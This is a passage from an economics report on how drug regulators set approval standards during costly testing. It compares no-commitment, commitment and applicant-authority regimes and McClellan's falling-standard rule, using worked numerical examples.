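Henry and Ottaviani call the regime in which the regulator makes no binding promise *no commitment*. At each moment the applicant can test, apply for approval or abandon the product. If it applies and the regulator refuses, the applicant may go back to testing or give up, so a refusal is in effect a request for more evidence.

At the break-even belief the regulator loses nothing by waiting. As the belief rises, approval becomes more valuable and delay becomes more expensive, provided that the regulator discounts the future. It stops asking when the two effects balance. To find that point, write O for the odds at the approval standard and Ô for the break-even odds, which are 1.5 in the example. The regulator's payoff is then proportional to

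Ψ × (1 − Ô/O)

where Ψ is, as before, the present value of a dollar received when a good product reaches the standard. The bracket deducts the harm from the bad products that reach it too. Raising the log-odds of the standard by a small amount δ increases the bracket by δÔ/O, but it cuts Ψ by a fraction mδ, because approval comes later and less often. The gain and the loss are equal when

O = Ô × (1 + 1/m)

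This rearranges a condition in Henry and Ottaviani's online appendix. The number m depends on the discount rate, the information rate and how far the standard lies above the quitting belief, but not on the starting belief.

Now suppose both parties in the example discount at a rate of 0.1. If the applicant never quit, m would be 0.092, and the regulator would approve at odds of 17.9, a belief of 0.947. If the applicant quits at 0.35, m is 0.116 and the regulator approves at a slightly lower belief, 0.935, because the applicant will abandon some of the products the regulator makes wait. The applicant quits earlier when the regulator demands more, and the regulator responds to earlier quitting by demanding less.

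In equilibrium, each side's choice is the best reply to the other's. Henry and Ottaviani prove in their second proposition that exactly one equilibrium exists when both sides act only on the current belief. Its approval standard and quitting belief are both higher than under applicant authority. In the example, calculated here from their formulas, the regulator approves when the belief rises to 0.935, and the applicant quits when it falls to 0.346. The applicant abandons 79 percent of good products, and the regulator approves 1 percent of bad ones. The regulator's payoff is 0.066.

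### When waiting costs nothing

A more patient regulator can get worse evidence if testing costs money and the regulator cannot commit itself. When the discount rate in the example falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the standard rises to 0.958 and the applicant quits if the belief falls to 0.39, just below its starting value of 0.40. At a discount rate of 0.04, the quitting belief is above 0.40, so the applicant never tests the product.

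If the regulator loses nothing by waiting, its payoff rises with the approval standard all the way to certainty, for any belief below break-even at which the applicant would quit. But no applicant would pay for tests that could never satisfy the regulator, so a demand for certainty would deter all testing. Henry and Ottaviani rule out that outcome. If an applicant at a belief of 0.9 refused to test further, the regulator would rather approve the product than lose it, so a demand for certainty is not believable at that point.

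The regulator will not let an applicant abandon a product while the belief is above the break-even point of 0.60, so the quitting belief can rise no higher than that. At exactly 0.60, the regulator is indifferent between all standards, and the applicant is willing to quit only if the standard is about 0.992. As the discount rate goes to zero, the equilibrium therefore approaches a standard of about 0.992 and a quitting belief of 0.60. If the starting belief is below 0.60, no applicant tests the product, whatever its real quality. With the same numbers, a regulator that could promise a standard of 0.84 and keep the promise would get a payoff of 0.174.

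This collapse depends on tests being costly. If testing is free and neither side loses anything by waiting, the applicant never gives up, the regulator waits for certainty, and both learn the truth.

### What a promise changes

In the regime Henry and Ottaviani call *evaluator commitment*, the regulator fixes S before testing begins and keeps to it. The applicant then picks its quitting belief, so the regulator chooses among pairs of S and s like those in the table. Henry and Ottaviani show in their third proposition that, whenever testing takes place, the regulator promises a standard above break-even but below the one it would end up with if it could not commit.

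The regulator always gains by committing to a standard slightly below the no-commitment one. Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and the regulator lowers the standard from its no-commitment level of 0.935 to 0.92. If the applicant did not react, the regulator would lose only 0.3 percent of its payoff, because 0.935 was already its best reply and small changes near a maximum have little effect. But the lower standard leads the applicant to quit at 0.318 instead of 0.346, which raises the regulator's payoff from 0.066 to 0.094. The gain is large because the applicant had been quitting much too early from the regulator's point of view.

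The best promise at this discount rate is 0.82, which gives the regulator a payoff of 0.150, more than twice what it gets without commitment. The applicant's expected profit also rises, from under 1 percent of the value of approval to about 11 percent. Whether giving the applicant more power would benefit the public even more depends on the cost of the tests.

The regulator should promise a higher standard for a product that starts out more promising. Without discounting, the best standard is 0.71 for a product that starts at 0.2, 0.84 for one that starts at 0.4 and 0.90 for one that starts at 0.6. Henry and Ottaviani give two reasons. A promising product is more likely to reach the standard, so a standard that is too low will more often lead to an approval the regulator would have preferred to delay. Such a product is also less likely to come near the quitting belief, so the regulator gains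 less by encouraging the applicant to persist.

Products that start out weaker face a lower standard, but they need more evidence to meet it. Going from 0.2 to 0.71 multiplies the odds by 9.8, compared with 7.9 for going from 0.4 to 0.84 and 6 for going from 0.6 to 0.90. If the regulator held every product to 0.84, the product that starts at 0.2 would never be tested, because the applicant would quit at 0.22 and the product is already below that. If it instead required evidence that multiplies the odds by 8 for every product, the standards would be 0.67, 0.84 and 0.92, fairly close to the best ones of 0.71, 0.84 and 0.90. So a rule written in terms of evidence, which is how drug regulators usually write theirs, can adjust to the starting belief without anyone having to state it.

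The regulator is tempted to change its standard during testing because the standard it prefers depends on the starting belief. If the belief about a product rises from 0.4 to 0.6 during testing, a regulator choosing afresh would pick 0.90 instead of the 0.84 it announced. If the belief falls, the regulator would want a lower standard than it announced, which raises the question of whether a promise should allow for disappointing results in advance.

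The regulator is right to promise leniency only because the applicant pays for the tests and the regulator always wants more of them. In a 2014 draft, Henry and Ottaviani studied a case in which research also costs the regulator something and the applicant keeps testing bad products for too long. In that case, the regulator may do best to announce a standard so high that the applicant does not begin testing.

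*Testing under Information Manipulation* (Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, 2021) also gives both answers, using a model with a different structure. The applicant has a high or low type and can improve the signal it sends. The decision-maker commits to a standard of evidence that should discourage low types from doing this and encourage high types. If discouraging low types matters more, the standard should be harsh when the applicant is probably a low type and soft when it is probably a high type. The pattern reverses if encouraging high types matters more. Henry and Ottaviani's regulator resembles this second case, since it is lenient with unpromising products to keep the applicant working.

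### What makes the promise credible

In Henry and Ottaviani's reading, the FDA worked under something like the no-commitment regime after the 1938 law and could set standards in advance after the 1962 amendments.

A regulator can have the power to set standards without being committed to keeping them. The 2014 draft called such a commitment "not easy to achieve" and said that the FDA commits itself to a sequence of steps more than to a standard. The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, a looser phrase than the "preponderance of evidence" that Congress could have chosen. Looser wording makes it easier for an agency to ask for another trial without breaking any rule.

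Written guidance leaves less room for reinterpretation and stays in place when officials change. But it does not legally bind the agency, so something else must deter the agency from breaking it.

The usual answer is that a regulator keeps its word to protect its reputation. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, argues that the FDA can do this because it deals with so many drugs. If it breaks a promise on one, companies will expect the same on the next, and the agency will be back in the bad equilibrium.

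In the example, with a discount rate of 0.1, the regulator promises to approve once the belief reaches 0.82. If it breaks the promise at that point and goes back to asking for more evidence whenever it likes, it gains about 0.07 on that product. It then gets 0.066 instead of 0.150 on each later product of the same kind, a loss of 0.084. One similar application in the near future is therefore enough to make breaking the promise unprofitable.

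Reputation can hold the regulator to its standard only if later applicants can recognise a breach. In the model, everyone sees the belief and knows the standard. In practice, an agency that asks for another trial can say the evidence fell short, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether that is true. Reputation should also protect applicants better in fields with many similar products than in those where the regulator rarely sees the same kind twice.

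A regulator can also keep the power to ask for more evidence while limiting how it uses that power. In the protocol of *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026), the regulator first fixes a tolerance parameter, which determines how much evidence is enough. After seeing the results of each trial, it either approves or requires another, and the process ends without approval if the evidence is still too weak after a set number of steps. A request for another trial then follows from the rule and gives no reason to suspect that the regulator has changed its mind.

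Expectations alone might also hold a standard in place. Henry and Ottaviani's applicant has to keep testing or abandon the product, so the regulator can get much more evidence by refusing to decide. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* points out that the result changes if the applicant may pause without giving up and testing also costs the regulator something. Suppose everyone expects testing to go on until 0.84 and then stop. If the applicant pauses at 0.7, the regulator waits for it to resume, so pausing achieves nothing. If it pauses at 0.84, the regulator expects no more evidence and approves, so the standard holds without anyone having promised it.

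The same argument supports 0.65 or 0.95 or, if the costs are small enough, any other standard above break-even. There may even be an outcome in which the regulator expects too little evidence to justify waiting and decides at once, so the applicant never gets to persuade it. A regulator that cannot commit therefore does not always end up with Henry and Ottaviani's strict standard. The standard can instead depend on what each side expects of the other, and published rules and past decisions could then matter even if they are not binding.

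McClellan finds something similar without pauses. In a version of his model without commitment, there is an equilibrium with the same outcome as the best rule the regulator could have committed to, although under that rule the standard depends on past results as well as the current belief.

There is some evidence that companies respond when a regulator announces a lower standard. After many failed trials of Alzheimer's drugs, the FDA proposed in February 2018 to drop one of the criteria for a successful trial. McClellan cites press reports in which people in the field said the change gave them more confidence to run bold trials. These are statements of intent, and he does not report how many trials followed.

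## Which division of power serves the public best?

The regulator in the example does best by committing to a standard of 0.84. But its payoff leaves out the applicant, who pays for the tests and gains from approval. Henry and Ottaviani therefore rank the arrangements by the sum of both payoffs, which their planner maximises. By that measure, applicant authority often beats commitment, although it brings the regulator no benefit.

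### How the planner would test

The planner approves at a lower belief than a regulator who thinks only of users, because the planner pays for the tests and also takes into account that delay postpones the applicant's gain.

After bad results, a planner facing the same approval standard as the applicant would usually keep testing for longer. If the standard is above the regulator's break-even belief, each approval has an expected benefit to users, which the applicant ignores when deciding whether to continue. If the standard equals the break-even belief, approvals bring users no expected gain or loss, so the applicant quits exactly when the planner would.

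### How the three arrangements compare

Applicant authority has the lowest approval standard of the three arrangements, so it has the most false approvals and the fewest false rejections.

In their fourth proposition, Henry and Ottaviani show that costly testing leads to too many false rejections under all three arrangements. The one exception is a particular testing cost at which the planner's standard equals the regulator's break-even belief and applicant authority reproduces the planner's choice.

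The first part of their fifth proposition confirms that, as in the previous section's example, both the regulator and the applicant are better off with commitment than without it.

The choice between commitment and applicant authority depends on how much testing costs and how much harm delay does. If testing is free and delay is harmless, commitment is clearly better, because the regulator learns the truth about every product, whereas an applicant with authority gets many bad ones approved.

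Testing costs favour applicant authority in two ways. Under a lenient standard the applicant gives up later, so fewer good products are lost. Costs also lower the standard that the planner would choose. In Henry and Ottaviani's example, the planner's standard falls towards 0.45 as tests become more expensive, while the regulator's break-even belief stays at 0.6. Beyond a certain cost, 0.6 is stricter than the planner wants, and any promised standard above 0.6 is further from the planner's. Applicant authority gives the higher total once testing costs exceed some level (Proposition 5, part 2). If both parties discount the future heavily enough, it does so at every testing cost.

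Henry and Ottaviani add that the result holds even if the regulator can lower its standard after disappointing tests, because the regulator would never set it below its break-even belief.

### A reversal in the example

The example again uses an initial belief of 0.40, an information rate of 1 and no discounting. Approval is worth 4 units of testing cost to the applicant. This ratio determines when the applicant quits, but it does not determine how large the applicant's gain is relative to the stakes for users.

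The table gives expected payoffs for two cases, calculated here from the formulas in the earlier sections. In the first, approval is worth 1 to the applicant, the same as a good product is worth to users, and a unit of testing costs 0.25. In the second, approval is worth 0.1 to the applicant and a unit of testing costs 0.025. The applicant tests the same way in both cases.

| Applicant's gain | Arrangement | Users | Applicant | Total |
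|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applicant authority (0.60) | 0 | 0.434 | 0.434 |
| 1 | Commitment (0.84) | 0.174 | 0.103 | 0.277 |
| 1 | Planner's choice | −0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | Applicant authority (0.60) | 0 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 0.1 | Commitment (0.84) | 0.174 | 0.010 | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | Planner's choice | 0.372 | −0.047 | 0.325 |

Applicant authority is clearly better for the public when the applicant's gain is 1 and much worse when it is 0.1. The ranking reverses at a gain of about 0.52, roughly half of what a good product is worth to users.

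The planner's choices differ even more. With the larger gain, the planner approves the product without testing. The product is more likely to be bad than good, and users lose 0.5 on average, but the applicant's gain of 1 outweighs that loss. With the smaller gain, the planner tests until the belief reaches 0.98 or falls to 0.03. This takes 3.5 units of testing on average and costs more than the applicant earns.

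If the applicant gains more from approval than users lose from a bad product, the planner wants to approve everything. This holds in Henry and Ottaviani's first figure, where the applicant gains 1.7 and users lose 1.5. To compare the arrangements, they use a gain of 1.5 and a loss of 6, so approving a bad product causes a net loss.

By the fifth proposition, the cost of testing also matters. If the applicant's gain is 1 and the testing cost drops from 0.25 to 0.05, applicant authority is still slightly ahead, by 0.59 to 0.56. At a cost of 0.025, commitment leads by 0.65 to 0.62, and the regulator promises a standard above 0.99. Applicant authority matches the planner exactly at a cost of about 0.11.

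### Should the firm's gain count at all?

The case for applicant authority depends on counting a dollar of profit as equal to a dollar of benefit to patients. Economists often do this, but it is not the only option. In Baron and Myerson's *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), the regulator maximizes a weighted sum of consumers' surplus and the firm's profit. Guo and Shmaya (2025) study the same problem and give consumers at least as much weight as the firm, so equal weights are the most favourable to profit within their range. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* leaves the firm's profit out of social utility altogether.

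In the example with the larger gain, the ranking switches when the planner gives the applicant's payoff a weight of about 0.52. A regulator that gave profit half weight would slightly prefer commitment.

Boardman, Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Standing in Cost‐Benefit Analysis*, discuss whose gains and losses an analysis should include. They note that most government agencies offer only permissive or vague guidance. If a national regulator counts only its own residents, it leaves out the profits of a foreign company's foreign shareholders but still counts local patients in full.

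At the switching point, the applicant gets about a third of what a good product is worth to both sides together. Nordyke, Campbell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 studies of the share that drug manufacturers get in *What Proportion of the Total Value Generated by New Drugs Accrues to Manufacturers?* The manufacturers' share averaged 16.9 percent in the 15 studies that valued health by what people would pay for it, and 42.8 percent when the reviewers included estimates that also counted the care a limited health budget can no longer afford.

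*The Value of Medical Innovation Versus Industry Rewards* (2023) used more than 9,000 measures of cost-effectiveness. The median share for drugs was about 6 percent if patients value a year of life in full health at $450,000, and about 18 percent if they value it at $150,000. Most of these estimates are well below a third, so the example with the smaller gain seems more realistic for a typical drug. But the switching point also depends on the cost of testing and the starting belief, so a third is not a general threshold.

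A further objection is that Henry and Ottaviani count profits from ineffective products the same as any other profit. If the planner ignores these profits, the totals for the larger gain become 0.20 under applicant authority and 0.23 under commitment, so commitment does better. The total falls more under applicant authority because 39 percent of ineffective products are approved, compared with 8 percent under commitment.

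The firm's revenue is mostly money that patients or insurers have paid. If the users' loss of 1.5 already includes the price, then leaving out the firm's revenue counts a transfer as a loss to society. Whether a seller deserves credit for money earned from a useless drug is a moral question, like whether a thief's gain should offset the victim's loss.

Firms may also profit less from bad products. In McClellan's version of the model, the applicant's payoff from a bad product can lie anywhere between its payoff from a good one and the regulator's loss. An applicant that expected lawsuits would care whether its product was good, which would reduce its conflict with the regulator.

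### What the price does

Henry and Ottaviani then treat the applicant's gain as a price P that patients pay. The price moves money from one side to the other, so it does not change the planner's choice. It does change how the two parties behave. A higher price makes the applicant more persistent and patients harder to satisfy, because they lose more on a bad product and gain less on a good one. Their break-even belief becomes

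(harm from a bad product + P)/(benefit of a good product + harm from a bad product)

Their sixth proposition states that applicant authority is better than commitment if the price is above some threshold, and worse if it is below.

The example with the smaller gain illustrates this. Before accounting for price, a good drug is worth 1.1 to patients and a bad one harms them by 1.4. Testing costs 0.025 per unit, and the starting belief is 0.40. The totals are again this report's own calculations.

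| Price | Break-even belief | Total, applicant authority | Total, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

At a price of 1.0, patients want to be 96 percent sure before they buy, and the applicant earns enough to keep testing until they are. Applicant authority then almost matches the planner's total of 0.325. Commitment does worse because a regulator acting for patients would promise a standard above 0.999, and the extra certainty costs the two sides together more than it is worth to them.

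So a high price can have much of the same effect as a strict regulator because it leaves patients with very little benefit. At a price of 1.0, a good drug is worth only 0.1 to them after they have paid.

These results assume that the price is fixed before testing begins. Henry and Ottaviani defend this assumption for drugs by arguing that the agencies that approve them usually do not set their prices; in the United States, insurers mostly negotiate them. If the applicant could set the price when it asked for approval, it would take the whole benefit of the drug, so it would want exactly what the planner wants and the division of power would make no difference. If the regulator set the price at that point, it would choose zero, and an applicant that foresaw this would not test at all.

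### A regulator that also counts the firm's costs

A drug agency need not consider only patients. Henry and Ottaviani also study a regulator that acts as the planner, weighing the firm's profits and testing costs as well as patients' interests. Such a regulator can do worse than a stricter one.

Under applicant authority, a regulator that counts gains to both the applicant and patients approves at the belief where their combined gain is zero, so the money spent on tests is wasted. In the example with a price of 0.1, this regulator breaks even at a belief of 0.56, and the total is −0.01. If it delegates the decision to someone who cares only about patients and breaks even at 0.60, the total is +0.04.

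By the seventh proposition, such a handover helps when the initial belief about the product is below the planner's break-even level but high enough for the applicant to test it. The handover also helps with somewhat more promising products, provided that the price is neither too low nor too high. Henry and Ottaviani suggest that this may explain why early American drug regulation left so much to the doctors' association, which naturally represented patients. Once the government can commit to a standard, it has no reason to hand over the decision.

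A regulator that takes both sides' interests into account and can commit may also want fewer tests than the applicant does. Proposition 8 describes two ways to discourage testing.

The regulator can *block* research on an unpromising product by setting a standard so high that the applicant never starts testing. For the same drug, but with a price of 1 and a testing cost of 0.25, the planner would test only products that start at a belief between about 0.29 and 0.79. The applicant, hoping to earn the price, would test a product that starts at 0.25 under any standard below about 0.88. To prevent those trials, the regulator has to announce a standard above 0.88, even though it would approve a product at a lower belief. No product ever has to meet this standard, because it deters the applicant from testing.

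For more promising products, the regulator allows testing but may set a tougher standard than it would if it could not commit. In the same example, with a starting belief of 0.40, it would approve without commitment once the belief reached about 0.79, but it promises to wait until about 0.86. The applicant then quits sooner after bad results, and the total rises from 0.008 to 0.017. This is the opposite of the advice for a regulator that cares only about users.

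Whether the regulator should be lenient or tough depends on the product's price. When the price is low, the applicant tests too little and the regulator should encourage more testing. When the price is high, the applicant tests too much. Henry and Ottaviani illustrate this with a drug worth 7 to patients if it is good and −6 if it is bad. At a price of 0.1, the regulator should be lenient and should raise its standard for products that start out more promising. At 3.5, it should be tough, especially with less promising products. At 5, the best standard to commit to changes abruptly at a certain starting belief that the drug is good. Just below that belief the regulator blocks testing, and just above it the regulator sets a markedly lower standard.

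Henry and Ottaviani see a sign that companies sometimes test too much in a 2017 New York Times report, which said that about 1,000 trials of immunotherapy, a kind of cancer treatment, were under way and that companies struggled to find patients for them. The report supports part of the argument, because each trial makes it harder for others to recruit and a company has no reason to consider its effect on others. But the remedy in the model discourages trials of unpromising products, and a shortage of patients does not show that the products were unpromising.

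### People outside the bargain

The sum of the applicant's and users' payoffs leaves out everyone else, such as patients who lose care because a health system spent its budget on a new drug. Woods, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the shares of the value of branded pharmaceuticals accruing to manufacturers*, examined 12 drugs appraised by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service in England. They compared the health each drug produced with the health the same money would have bought elsewhere. The results ranged from a gain of 94 percent of the drug's potential benefit to a loss of 160 percent. In many cases the benefits did not make up for the payments to manufacturers, even after cheaper generic versions became available.

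The planner can subtract such a harm from the value of each approval. This reduces the value of applicant authority more than that of commitment, because 58 percent of products in the example are approved under applicant authority and 29 percent under commitment. When the applicant's gain is 1, a harm of about 0.53 per approval is enough to remove the advantage of applicant authority.

Trial participants also bear a risk that the applicant's testing cost may not fully reflect. In the example, this risk slightly favours applicant authority, because the average test lasts 0.60 units instead of 0.75. But the lower standard also brings weaker products into testing, so participants may face more risk overall. One way to represent this risk is to give the regulator its own testing cost, smaller than the applicant's, as McClellan's model does, so that the regulator takes the cost of further testing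 into account.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, add withdrawal and liability to the model, which can make an early approval less dangerous.

### More than two kinds of product, and better informed applicants

Unlike Henry and Ottaviani's model, *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* allows for products that work only a little. Efficacy can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the regulator tests whether it exceeds a required baseline. But society gets the same benefit from every approved product, regardless of efficacy, and the only protection against bad products is a cap on the rate of false approvals. In the paper's antibiotic simulation, sales are worth $240 million to the firm and approval is worth $2,000 million to society. The $2,000 million is an assumption that the simulation varies, but it implies that the firm gains only about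 12% as much as society.

The argument for applicant authority also depends on the applicant needing an incentive to gather information. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) studies an applicant who already has the information, such as a loan officer who knows the borrower and earns a reward when the bank grants the loan. The decision-maker can let the applicant decide, or can ask for a recommendation and keep the final say. If the applicant's bias is small and the decision-maker has no information of her own, both arrangements lead to the same result, because she always follows the recommendation. If the bias is large and she would refuse without advice, she ignores the recommendation and refuses, which is better for her than letting the applicant decide. If she has information of her own, asking for advice is better than delegating.

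Giving the applicant power never helps the decision-maker in that setting, because it produces no new evidence. But in Henry and Ottaviani's model, it helps because the applicant keeps testing after bad results and gets its gain from approval sooner. A regulator who doubts that the applicant's gain should count can count only the extra testing as a benefit, and in the example, the extra testing under applicant authority is worth nothing to users.

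## Should the standard fall after disappointing results?

In every arrangement so far, the approval standard stays the same throughout testing. When results disappoint, the applicant quits and both sides get nothing, even if both would then have been better off with a lower standard. McClellan asks what a regulator should do if it can commit to any rule, including one that depends on the whole history of results.

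His model is close to Henry and Ottaviani's. Test results are public, the applicant pays for most or all of the testing, and the regulator cannot pay the applicant. The regulator announces its rule before testing starts and keeps to it, while the applicant can quit at any time.

A fixed standard is inferior because the applicant can quit at any moment. If one party controlled both the testing and the decision, it would choose two fixed limits, as Wald's decision-maker does. McClellan shows that a fixed standard is still best if the applicant can refuse to take part only at the outset and must otherwise keep testing for as long as the rule requires.

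### A second chance instead of a rejection

McClellan compares two rules to show why a fixed standard falls short. Under Mechanism One, the regulator keeps its standard until the applicant quits. Under Mechanism Two, it lowers the standard at the moment the applicant would have quit.

In the running example, without discounting, the belief about the product starts at 0.40, and the regulator promises to approve if the belief reaches 0.84, the regulator's best fixed standard. The applicant quits if the belief falls to 0.22, which happens 71 percent of the time. The regulator's payoff is 0.174.

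Now suppose the regulator cuts the standard to 0.70 when the belief reaches 0.22. The applicant carries on and quits only if the belief falls to 0.15. From 0.22, the chance of reaching 0.70 first is about one in eight, and an approval at 0.70 is worth 0.25 to the regulator. The cut therefore adds

0.71 × 0.126 × 0.25 = 0.022

to the regulator's payoff, which rises to 0.196. The cut costs the regulator nothing elsewhere, because products that do well from the start still have to reach 0.84. The applicant gains too, since it now has a further chance of approval. The share of good products lost falls from 39 to 24 percent, while the share of bad products approved rises from 8 to 12 percent.

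The same argument works against any fixed standard above the break-even belief. When the applicant is about to quit, the regulator can always do better by lowering the standard slightly while keeping it above break-even, because this preserves a small chance of a worthwhile approval.

### The best rule

A single cut from 0.84 to 0.70 is larger than necessary, because a smaller cut would also have kept the applicant testing, and the regulator could have made another one later. McClellan proves that the best rule makes the cuts as small as possible.

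The regulator keeps its initial standard until the belief falls to the point at which the applicant would quit. It then lowers the standard just enough to make further testing worthwhile for the applicant. It lowers the standard again each time the belief reaches a new low, and never raises it, even if results improve. Once the belief has fallen so far that another cut would do the regulator more harm than good, the regulator rejects the product. If testing costs the regulator nothing, this happens when the standard has fallen to the break-even belief.

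To find the size of each cut, we solve the earlier quitting formula for the standard instead of the belief, which gives the standard that makes an applicant quit at a given belief. The table, calculated for this report, uses the running example with a discount rate of 0.1.

| Lowest belief so far | Standard in force | Bad products among those approved at this standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 or higher | 0.94 | 6% |
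| 0.32 | 0.92 | 8% |
| 0.26 | 0.87 | 13% |
| 0.21 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.16 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 0.12 | 0.60, then rejection | 40% |

The best fixed standard at this discount rate is 0.82, which gives the regulator a payoff of 0.15. The falling standard starts much higher and gives a payoff of about 0.20. It does better because the regulator can stop applicants quitting after bad results by being lenient only with the products that had those results, instead of with every product.

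If the regulator lost nothing by waiting, there would be no stage with a fixed standard. The standard would start at the highest level the applicant would accept and begin to fall as soon as the test results reached a new low.

In this example, the applicant does worse under the falling standard because each cut is only just large enough to keep it from quitting. Its expected profit is less than 1 percent of the value of approval, compared with about 11 percent under the fixed standard of 0.82. If approval is worth as much to the applicant as a good product is to users, the two sides' payoffs add up to 0.26 under the fixed standard and 0.20 under the falling one. If approval is worth a tenth as much, the falling standard gives the higher total, 0.20 compared with 0.16. McClellan's rule is the best one for the regulator, whose aim differs from the planner's.

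### Why the lowest belief is enough

McClellan's best rule depends on the history of results only through the current belief and the lowest belief so far. Other rules could use that history differently, for example by cutting the standard sharply and raising it again later, or by rewarding a recovery.

The regulator prefers to keep its standard steady and has to lower it only when the applicant is about to quit. Under a steady standard, the applicant is closest to quitting when its belief reaches a new low. The lowest belief so far therefore determines how much the regulator has conceded, regardless of how the belief moved between lows.

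To prove this, McClellan first solves an easier problem in which the applicant can only choose a level from a limited list and quit when the evidence first falls to it. Each level that would tempt the applicant to quit adds lasting weight to the applicant's interests in the regulator's calculation. Between two such levels, the regulator faces an ordinary stopping problem with fixed weights, so a fixed standard is best. At each level, the added weight lowers the standard. As the list grows, the steps become a smooth decline. McClellan then checks that the applicant would not want to quit under any other plan either.

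The best schedule is also the same for every starting belief. In the table's example, a product that starts at 0.25 faces a standard of about 0.86 from the first day, and so does a product that starts at 0.40 once it has fallen to 0.25. Under fixed standards, Henry and Ottaviani's regulator has to set a different standard for each starting belief and is tempted to revise it as the belief changes.

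### Slow approvals are more often mistakes

Under a fixed standard of 0.84, 16 percent of approved products are bad, however long their tests took. Under the falling standard, 6 percent of products approved at the initial standard are bad, compared with 30 percent of those approved after the belief had fallen to 0.16. The belief takes time to fall and recover, so McClellan predicts that products approved after long testing are more often bad than those approved quickly.

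In a 2017 draft, McClellan tested this on drugs that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2013. He counted an approval as a mistake if the drug later left the market or received a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a label. Among 309 drugs on the standard route, longer trials were associated with more mistakes, and the estimated effect was 2.4 times its standard error. Among 61 drugs on expedited routes, he found no relationship. This matched his theory, in which the standard stays constant while a drug remains on the fast track, but the expedited sample was too small to rule out an effect as large as the one on the standard route. The published article omits the test.

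Even if better data confirmed the prediction, McClellan's explanation would not be the only possible one. He notes that Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki found a similar pattern with only one decision-maker when quality can take many values instead of two. In that case, long testing is a sign that the product is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

### When the applicant knows more than the regulator

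A company may know a lot about a drug from laboratory work and animal studies that the regulator never saw. In McClellan's model, before testing begins, the applicant gets a private signal that makes it either optimistic or pessimistic. The regulator offers two approval rules, and the applicant picks one.

The regulator would like to require less evidence from an applicant with good reason for optimism. But a pessimistic applicant also wants to provide less evidence, so it would claim to be optimistic.

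Suppose an optimistic applicant believes its product is good with probability 0.8 and a pessimistic one with probability 0.3. The regulator offers self-declared optimists approval as soon as the results multiply the odds that the product is good by 4. At that point, an honest optimist would believe its product is good with probability 0.94. A pessimist who lied would believe this with probability only 0.63, while the regulator would think the probability was 0.94.

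McClellan's solution is a *fast track* with a failure limit. The applicant needs less evidence at first. If the results fall to the limit, the regulator removes the applicant from the fast track and raises the standard, but testing can continue.

Suppose the limit is the point at which the results have halved the odds that the product is good. A good product has a 57 percent chance of quadrupling the odds before reaching the limit, and a bad product has a 14 percent chance. The honest optimist puts its chance of failing at 51 percent, and the lying pessimist puts its own at 73 percent. If approval is worth 4 units of testing and nobody discounts the future, raising the standard from 0.94 to 0.97 at the limit is enough to make the lying pessimist quit immediately. The honest optimist carries on because its belief is then 0.67, and under the new standard it would quit only if its belief fell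 to about 0.40. These figures were calculated for this report to illustrate the mechanism, and they do not describe the best possible fast track.

The higher standard harms the regulator as well as the honest applicant, because it is stricter than the regulator would like. But it applies only after bad results, which a pessimistic applicant considers more likely than an optimistic one does. The threat therefore deters liars while doing relatively little harm to honest applicants. Rejecting the product outright would deter liars no more, since a liar quits in either case, and the regulator would lose the further evidence from honest applicants.

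After the jump, the standard falls again whenever the belief reaches a new low, but only as fast as it can without tempting a pessimist to stay. Eventually it reaches the level that the regulator would have set for an applicant it knew to be optimistic, and from then on the ordinary rule applies. Pessimists who report honestly get a falling standard like the one in the table, usually with a more lenient starting level as a reward. That level may be below the break-even belief, so the regulator sometimes knowingly approves products at an expected loss.

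McClellan proves that the rule has this form when the optimistic applicant is optimistic enough, and he extends the result for optimists to other cases in *Supplement to "Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms"* (2022). He does not show that a fast track is always best, because a pessimistic applicant may need so much leniency to test at all that the optimist faces the higher standard throughout. In the supplement, he proves that the optimist's initial standard is no higher than the pessimist's if even the pessimist starts above the break-even belief. This condition is demanding for drugs, since more than 90 percent of those that enter clinical trials never win approval, according to the FDA figure in his 2017 draft. A fast track may still be best when the condition fails.

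### How expensive tests can help the regulator

When both sides have the same information, higher testing costs for the applicant always hurt the regulator, because the applicant needs more leniency to keep testing. McClellan's second proposition shows that with private information, higher costs can instead raise the regulator's payoff.

The proof uses an extreme case in which the applicant knows whether its product is good. If testing is free, an applicant with a bad product loses nothing by imitating one with a good product, so the regulator learns nothing from what applicants report. If the tests are also very noisy, they take too long to be useful, and if most products are bad, the regulator does hardly better than it would by rejecting everything.

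When tests are very expensive, an applicant with a bad product gives up immediately, because it expects to pay a great deal and probably fail. An applicant with a good product is willing to pay for a short test, because it is confident of the result. As the cost rises, the test needed to drive away bad products becomes shorter, and the regulator's payoff approaches what it would get if it knew which products were good. If 40 percent of products are good, that payoff is 0.40.

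McClellan sees this as a reason to make companies, rather than government agencies, pay for their drug trials. The argument is strongest when companies know much more than the regulator before testing starts. If they know little more, the ordinary effect dominates and cheaper tests are better. The proposition shows that higher costs can help, but not that present costs are too low.

McClellan's third proposition is that the regulator does better when the applicant privately knows whether its product is good than when the applicant shares the regulator's uncertainty. The regulator could offer both kinds of applicant the same falling standard. Informed applicants with bad products would quit earlier, so fewer of them would win approval by luck, and those with good products would never quit early.

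A regulator with a budget could also keep applicants testing by paying part of the cost. In an extension of the 2017 draft, the regulator's contribution grows whenever the evidence reaches a new low, which reduces the need to cut the standard. In *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, the regulator likewise commits to paying a fraction of the testing costs. Such payments would weaken the screening effect of expensive tests by making it cheaper for an applicant with a bad product to pretend that it is good.

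### Does the regulator have to commit?

A falling standard seems to depend heavily on the regulator keeping its promise. Suppose the standard has dropped to 0.70 and the results then recover. When the belief reaches 0.70, the regulator would rather ask for more evidence than approve. An applicant that expected this would have quit earlier.

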